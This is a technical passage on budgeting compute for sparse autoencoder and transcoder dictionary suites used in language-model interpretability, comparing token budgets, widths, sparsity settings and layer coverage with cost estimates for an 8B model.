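Current frontier models take much more compute to train than DeepSeek-V3 did, though less than many outsiders had assumed. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and many took considerably less.

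The 10^26 figure is an upper limit on the denominator. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic clarified that it also includes post-training, the later stage in which models learn to follow instructions and solve problems. Pretraining alone took less, so dividing a suite's compute by 10^26 gives the lowest possible ratio to pretraining compute for these models. Vladimir_Nesov, a commenter in the thread, points out that the word "most" allows for Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, to have taken more.

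To see what the limit implies, assume a model with 100 layers and a width of 16,384. Both numbers are guesses, since Anthropic hasn't published either. One residual-stream dictionary per layer would then take at least these multiples of the model's training compute:

| Latents per layer | Tokens per dictionary | Dense kernels | Sparse kernels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 16 billion | 0.3% | 0.06% |
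| 16 million | 40 billion | 13% | 2.2% |
| 34 million | 80 billion | 53% | 9% |
| 1 billion | 2.4 trillion | 470 times | 78 times |

These ratios are about an eighth of DeepSeek-V3's, because the model's training compute is 30 times as large while the suite needs only 3.7 times as much compute for the same latents and tokens. Training dictionaries as wide as the widest that Anthropic and OpenAI described in 2024 at every layer would now take a manageable amount of compute relative to training the model. This assumes that a larger model doesn't need more latents, but Gao and colleagues found that it does. If training the model had taken only 2 × 10^25 FLOP, all the ratios would be five times as high.

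A billion latents per layer is infeasible in every version of the calculation. If the whole suite used sparse kernels and the same compute as training the model, 10^26 FLOP, each dictionary could train on only about 30 billion tokens, or 30 per latent.

### Figures that remain unpublished

Anthropic withheld Claude 3 Sonnet's size for safety and competitive reasons and left the units off some of the plots in the paper. Without the width, the number of training steps and the model's pretraining compute, nobody outside the company can calculate what share of that compute the three dictionaries used.

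Less is missing for the later work, because the latent and token counts are public for both OpenAI's GPT-4 dictionary and Anthropic's largest Haiku transcoder. Calculating their training compute would require only GPT-4's width for the dictionary and Haiku's width and depth for the transcoder. A compute ratio would also require each model's pretraining compute, which neither company has released. Kaplan's limit applies to models from 2026, so it can't serve as the denominator for Claude 3 Sonnet or Claude 3.5 Haiku.

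## Choosing tokens, widths, sites and sparsity settings within a budget

A developer with a fixed budget can adjust four quantities: the number of tokens each dictionary trains on, its width, the number of sparsity settings, and the number of sites and layers covered. Dictionary training compute is proportional to each of these, but the other compute and storage requirements scale differently.

| Quantity doubled | Dictionary training | Shared forward pass | Activation store | Dictionary weights |
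|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per dictionary | doubles | doubles | doubles | same |
| Dictionary width | doubles | same | same | doubles |
| Sparsity settings | doubles | same | same | doubles |
| Sites or layers | doubles | same | doubles | doubles |

### Token budget

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark with eight measures of dictionary quality. Karvonen and colleagues used it to score dictionaries with about 16,000 latents at several points in a 500-million-token training run. Many of the measures had made most of their gains by 50 million tokens. Lieberum and colleagues' smallest training budget for Gemma Scope was 4 billion tokens, 80 times as many. Karvonen and colleagues caution that small gains in score can hide large differences in quality, and that wide dictionaries may need longer training.

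Later work supports this caution. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compares dictionaries trained on 5, 25 and 50 million activations with dictionaries trained on 500 million. Reconstruction was only modestly worse at 5 million and nearly the same at 50 million, but the latents were very different. Ghosh and colleagues paired each latent with its closest counterpart in the 500-million dictionary. They counted the two as the same if their encoder directions and their decoder directions both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, where 1 means identical. For one design on Gemma 2 2B, 2% of latents passed this test at 5 million activations, 17% at 25 million and 29% at 50 million. In one pair that failed, one latent was for medical topics and the other was for mathematical expressions and code.

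The match would not reach 100% at any budget, because dictionaries trained on the same data from different random starting weights also learn different latents. Independent runs might agree even less than these figures suggest, because the runs that Ghosh and colleagues compared seem to have shared their starting weights. In two of the three pairs they describe, the latent has the same index in both dictionaries.

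Reconstruction scores alone can fail to show that a token budget is too small. For probing or reconstruction with a narrow dictionary, 50 million tokens may be enough. Before basing an argument on a particular latent, a researcher should train a second dictionary on more data and check that the latent reappears.

### Dictionary width

chanind-goodfire varied width and tokens together, training twelve dictionaries on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. The main test used probes, which are simple classifiers that try to detect a labelled concept, here from at most five latents. In the table, the first number in each cell is the average probing score over 113 tasks, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The second number is the reconstruction error on rare, unusually large activations left out of training, as a multiple of the same dictionary's error on ordinary tokens.

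| Latents | 114 million tokens | 227 million | 455 million | 909 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,768 | 0.7853; 8× | 0.7859; 15× | 0.7835; 33× | 0.7847; 147× |
| 131,072 | 0.7895; 20× | 0.7835; 40× | 0.7918; 51× | 0.7783; 568× |
| 524,288 | 0.7775; 270× | 0.7800; 304× | 0.7747; 5,508× | 0.7812; 2,286× |

Training the largest dictionary on the most tokens takes 128 times as much compute as training the smallest on the fewest. The probing scores differ by 0.017 at most, and the benchmark can't reliably detect differences below 0.028. The extra compute probably didn't bring a large gain on these tasks, but the benchmark could have missed a small gain or loss.

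The error on rare activations mostly grew with both width and tokens. All twelve dictionaries used 8-bit optimizer averages, which make this error worse. With full-precision averages, the error still rose from 2.8 to 17 times the ordinary error as the width increased from 32,768 to 131,072. These activations occur mainly at the start of a text. *Llama Scope* left the start-of-text token out of training, and *Qwen-Scope* filtered out very large activations, so users of either suite should check reconstructions at the start of a text before relying on them.

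Llama Scope found that dictionaries with 131,072 latents reconstructed activations better than those with 32,768 when the number of active latents was the same. It also found a latent for Brexit in a wide dictionary, while the closest latent in the narrow one covered historical movements in general. The paper presents this as evidence that wide dictionaries learn new concepts in addition to common combinations of old ones.

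These findings are compatible because each measure answers a different question:

- Probing scores show how well a few latents capture concepts that somebody has already labelled. A Brexit latent would raise the score only if it helped with one of the 113 tasks.
- Reconstruction error covers everything in the activations, but a rare concept barely affects the average. The error can also fall because the dictionary has learned frequent combinations of concepts it already had.
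- Inspecting individual latents can establish that a dictionary has learned a new concept. The Brexit example came from a group of 36 related latents in one layer, so it doesn't show how many such concepts the wide dictionaries added.

None of these measures counts missing concepts. A developer who cares about particular rare concepts has to test for each one by name, as Templeton and colleagues did with London boroughs.

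Greater width can also make some latents worse. Karvonen and colleagues found more absorption in wider dictionaries of nearly every design. Absorption occurs when a general latent fails to activate on some examples of its concept because a more specific latent activates instead, so a latent for mammals might be inactive on pigs. For most designs, wider dictionaries also scored worse on how cleanly removing a few latents removes one concept.

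The second result is less reliable. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) found that this measure could fall as a dictionary trained, which would make an untrained dictionary look better than a trained one. Chanin did not test the absorption measure. The 113-task probing benchmark was the most reliable of the six measures in the audit, but it still distinguished poorly between variants of the same design.

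The Matryoshka design, which trains nested dictionaries of increasing width together, was an exception to this trend and showed only a slight increase in absorption. McDougall and colleagues used Matryoshka training for Gemma Scope 2, so absorption may be less of a problem in its wide dictionaries.

A dictionary that is too wide for its training often has many dead latents. He et al. aimed for about 10% inactive latents, counting those that never activated over 100,000 tokens. A latent for something that occurs once in a million tokens would usually be counted as inactive even if it worked perfectly. Templeton et al. used 10 million tokens, so their percentage of dead latents isn't comparable with He et al.'s.

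### Sparsity settings

Gemma Scope has about five sparsity settings per dictionary. Each setting required a full training run, so roughly four-fifths of the training compute went to settings beyond the first.

Karvonen and colleagues recommend 50 to 150 active latents per token as a compromise. Using fewer often makes each latent easier to interpret, but using more improves reconstruction and reduces absorption. Llama Scope uses a single setting of 50, the bottom of this range, and Qwen-Scope uses 50 and 100. McDougall and colleagues chose 10 and 100 for every layer of Gemma Scope 2, which suits comparisons between very sparse and moderately sparse descriptions.

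Many users need only one sparsity setting. For example, *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) used the Gemma Scope autoencoders that average close to 100 active latents, which the dictionary-loading library SAELens labels as canonical. Researchers comparing training methods need several settings, because many scores depend strongly on sparsity.

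Too few active latents can cause poor reconstruction and dead latents. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) trained dictionaries on artificial activations built from known concepts. In those tests, dead latents appeared to explain why the Matryoshka design did worse at its sparsest settings.

The right number of active latents may also depend on the layer. In *DLM-Scope*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries for diffusion language models, which write text by filling in masked tokens over several steps. Deep layers typically needed more active latents than shallow ones for similar reconstruction. A developer could use a higher setting in deep layers instead of training several settings at every layer. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) uses transcoders that allocate active latents across layers dynamically.

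### Sites and layers

Neighbouring layers have similar residual streams, so one dictionary can serve several of them. Ghilardi and colleagues measured the angles between the activations of different layers, grouped the most similar layers and trained one dictionary per group. Each dictionary had a budget of 1 billion tokens, whether it served one layer or several. To train a group's dictionary, they took each activation from a randomly chosen layer in the group.

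They tested the method on three small Pythia models. The table compares it with keeping a dictionary at every layer but making each one narrower, which saves the same compute. The loss increase is the rise in the model's prediction error when the dictionary's reconstruction replaces the real activation.

| Model | Layers | Groups | Compute saved | Unexplained variance, grouped | Unexplained variance, narrower | Loss increase, grouped | Loss increase, narrower |
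|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 12 | 6 | 42.5% | 0.108 | 0.115 | 6.0% | 7.4% |
| Pythia-410M | 24 | 9 | 53.3% | 0.138 | 0.146 | 5.9% | 7.1% |
| Pythia-1B | 16 | 6 | 53.7% | 0.182 | 0.188 | 6.4% | 8.1% |

Compared with full-width dictionaries at every layer, grouping raised the unexplained variance by about 0.015 and the loss increase by about 0.6 percentage points. Automated interpretability scores hardly changed. On every model, grouping also worked better than narrowing the dictionaries. The evidence covers only the residual stream of models with up to a billion parameters, so a developer with a larger model should first test grouping on a few neighbouring layers.

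Leaving layers out saves more. Wang and colleagues covered six layers spread over the depth of each model, which cuts the dictionary compute for a 32-layer model by 81%. McDougall and colleagues concentrated Gemma Scope 2's widest range of dictionaries at four layers, about 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of the way through each model. Skipping layers leaves them without their own dictionaries but doesn't reduce the quality of the remaining ones. A dictionary from another layer is a poor substitute unless the two layers are close, because reconstruction gets worse as the angle between their activations grows.

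The skipped layers matter mainly for tracing computations, and much less for steering a model or detecting a concept.

Developers can usually reuse a base model's dictionaries on its instruction-tuned version instead of training separate ones. He et al. ran their residual-stream dictionaries on the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B and found no significant loss of quality except at the last layer. Wang et al. got a similar result for the diffusion model Dream-7B, where only the deepest of the six layers they tested needed its own dictionary.

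### Small projects

A SAEBench author estimated that training six dictionaries on Gemma 2 2B costs about $1, with about 16,000 latents, a different sparsity setting and 200 million tokens for each. Dense training of the six takes 5.4 × 10^17 FLOP, and one pass of the tokens through the first half of the model adds 4.0 × 10^17. Together they take about half an hour on an H100 at 50% utilisation, or $1.60 at $3 an hour. The $1 estimate is about right, particularly for someone with cheaper hardware.

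DLM-Scope, a larger example, typically trained 36 dictionaries per model, with six sparsity settings at each of six layers. Each dictionary had about 16,000 latents and was trained on about 150 million tokens. The paper did the same for two ordinary language models as a comparison. For one of them, LLaMA-3-8B, training all 36 dictionaries takes 4.3 × 10^18 FLOP, or about 2.4 H100-hours at 50% utilisation. A single forward pass shared by all the dictionaries adds 1.4 hours, for a total cost of about $11. Running the whole model again for each dictionary would raise the cost to about $150. The finished dictionaries take up about 19 GB at 32-bit precision.

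Developers can test training settings on artificial data without running a language model. *SynthSAEBench* reports that training a dictionary with 4,096 latents takes 15 to 20 minutes on one H100, which costs no more than $1. Because the true concepts are known, developers can directly measure how many the dictionary found. Settings that work on artificial data still need a test on real activations.

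### An 8B model at three budgets

The example below covers every layer of a model with the dimensions of Llama-3.1-8B: 32 layers, a width of 4,096, 8.03 billion parameters and 15 trillion pretraining tokens. The small suite covers only the residual stream. The medium and large suites also cover the attention and MLP outputs and include transcoders.

Utilisation is the main uncertainty in the running time. chanind-goodfire reported 0.127 seconds per batch of 4,096 tokens for a 262,144-latent dictionary on an H100, or about 24% of the chip's peak by the 12dW count. The table therefore gives hours at both 50% and 24% utilisation.

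| | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latents per dictionary | 32,768 | 32,768 | 32,768 and 131,072 |
| Sparsity settings | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Tokens per dictionary | 200 million | 1 billion | 8 billion |
| Dictionaries | 32 | 128 | 512 |
| FLOP, with one forward pass | 1.4 × 10^19 | 2.2 × 10^20 | 1.7 × 10^22 |
| Share of pretraining compute | 0.002% | 0.03% | 2.3% |
| H100-hours at 50% utilisation | 8 | 125 | 9,300 |
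| H100-hours at 24% utilisation | 16 | 260 | 19,400 |
| Cost at $3 an hour | $23–47 | $370–780 | $28,000–58,000 |
| Dictionary weights, 16-bit | 17 GB | 69 GB | 687 GB |
| Activation store, 16-bit, if kept | 52 TB | 1.0 PB | 8.4 PB |

These figures leave out tuning and failed runs.

All three suites can be trained without storing activations. At 32-bit precision, training all the small suite's dictionaries at once takes 137 GB of memory, and the medium suite takes 550 GB, which fits on one machine with eight H100s. The large suite needs 5.5 TB, so on the same machine the developer would train it in about ten groups, running the model once per group. The nine extra passes would cost about $2,000, while storing the activations would cost about $5,100 a day.

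The small suite is enough to look for latents to steer with, or to follow a concept through the residual stream. It can't show which attention or MLP output added that concept. If Templeton and colleagues' rule for rare concepts applies here, the suite would miss most concepts that occur much less often than once in 33,000 tokens.

The medium suite adds the sites needed for tracing, and its longer training should make its latents more reproducible. Its dictionaries are no wider, so it misses the same rare concepts.

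The large suite moves that threshold to about once in 130,000 tokens and lets researchers compare widths and sparsity settings. It omits the million-latent and cross-layer dictionaries that Gemma Scope 2 includes. Training its dictionaries takes 80 times as much compute as training the medium suite's, with a factor of eight from tokens, five from width and two from the second sparsity setting. The second sparsity setting is the hardest of the three to justify, and dropping it would save about $14,000 at 50% utilisation.

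A developer with about $1,400 could instead widen every dictionary in the medium suite to 131,072 latents and keep the 1-billion-token budget. For finding rarer concepts, this is probably a better first use of extra money than increasing the token budget eightfold. Someone who needs stable latents more than rare ones should increase the token budget first.

### Whether a full suite repays its cost

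Simple methods often do better than dictionaries on the tasks used to test dictionaries. Karvonen and colleagues report that baselines beat dictionaries on several SAEBench tasks. On the 113 probing tasks, a classifier reading the raw activations of Gemma 2 2B scored 0.926, while none of the twelve dictionaries in the grid above exceeded 0.792. Training such a classifier takes far less compute than training a suite of dictionaries.

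The probing comparison is uneven because the dictionary probes could use only one to five latents. When Karvonen and colleagues limited probes on the raw activations to equally few entries, every dictionary did significantly better than those probes. Dictionaries concentrate information about a concept in a few latents, which makes it easier for a person to read, but a classifier can use the whole vector when only the right answer matters. If the concept is known and labelled examples exist, there is little reason to train a dictionary for it.

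A model's own neurons are another alternative that requires no additional training. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* reaches the conclusion in its title, and the subtitle of *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* is "Many Transcoder Features Are Neurons in Disguise". A developer could reasonably test the neurons before training MLP dictionaries.

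Dictionaries are more useful when nobody knows in advance which concept to look for. In one example from *Qwen-Scope*, a Qwen3 model answered an English prompt partly in Chinese. The Qwen Team ranked the latents by how strongly they activated on the response and found one for Chinese text. Suppressing it removed the Chinese. A classifier for Chinese text could also have detected the problem, but the ranking didn't require anyone to guess the cause first. This is a single example, and it needed only residual-stream dictionaries.

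The other argument for a full suite is that its developers train it once and many projects can use it. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* used transcoders from an earlier project, each with 163,840 latents, to trace computations in Qwen3 models. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, which questions the value of such shared weights, used Gemma Scope 2, Llama Scope and two other collections. Google DeepMind credits the first Gemma Scope with enabling work on hallucination, finding secret knowledge in a model and training safer models.

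Sharing dictionaries also has a scientific benefit. Separate training runs produce different latents, so two groups that train their own dictionaries may not be able to check each other's claims about a particular latent. With released weights, both can examine the same one. For this reason, He and colleagues hoped that open suites would give researchers a common language.

The number of projects that must share a suite before it saves money depends on how many dictionaries each project needs. Training one 131,072-latent dictionary at the middle layer of the example model on 8 billion tokens costs about $180 at 50% utilisation, including the forward pass. If each project needs only one such dictionary, about 150 projects would have to share the large suite to match its cost. A project that needs one at every layer and site would spend about $11,300, so the suite costs less than three such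 projects training their own.
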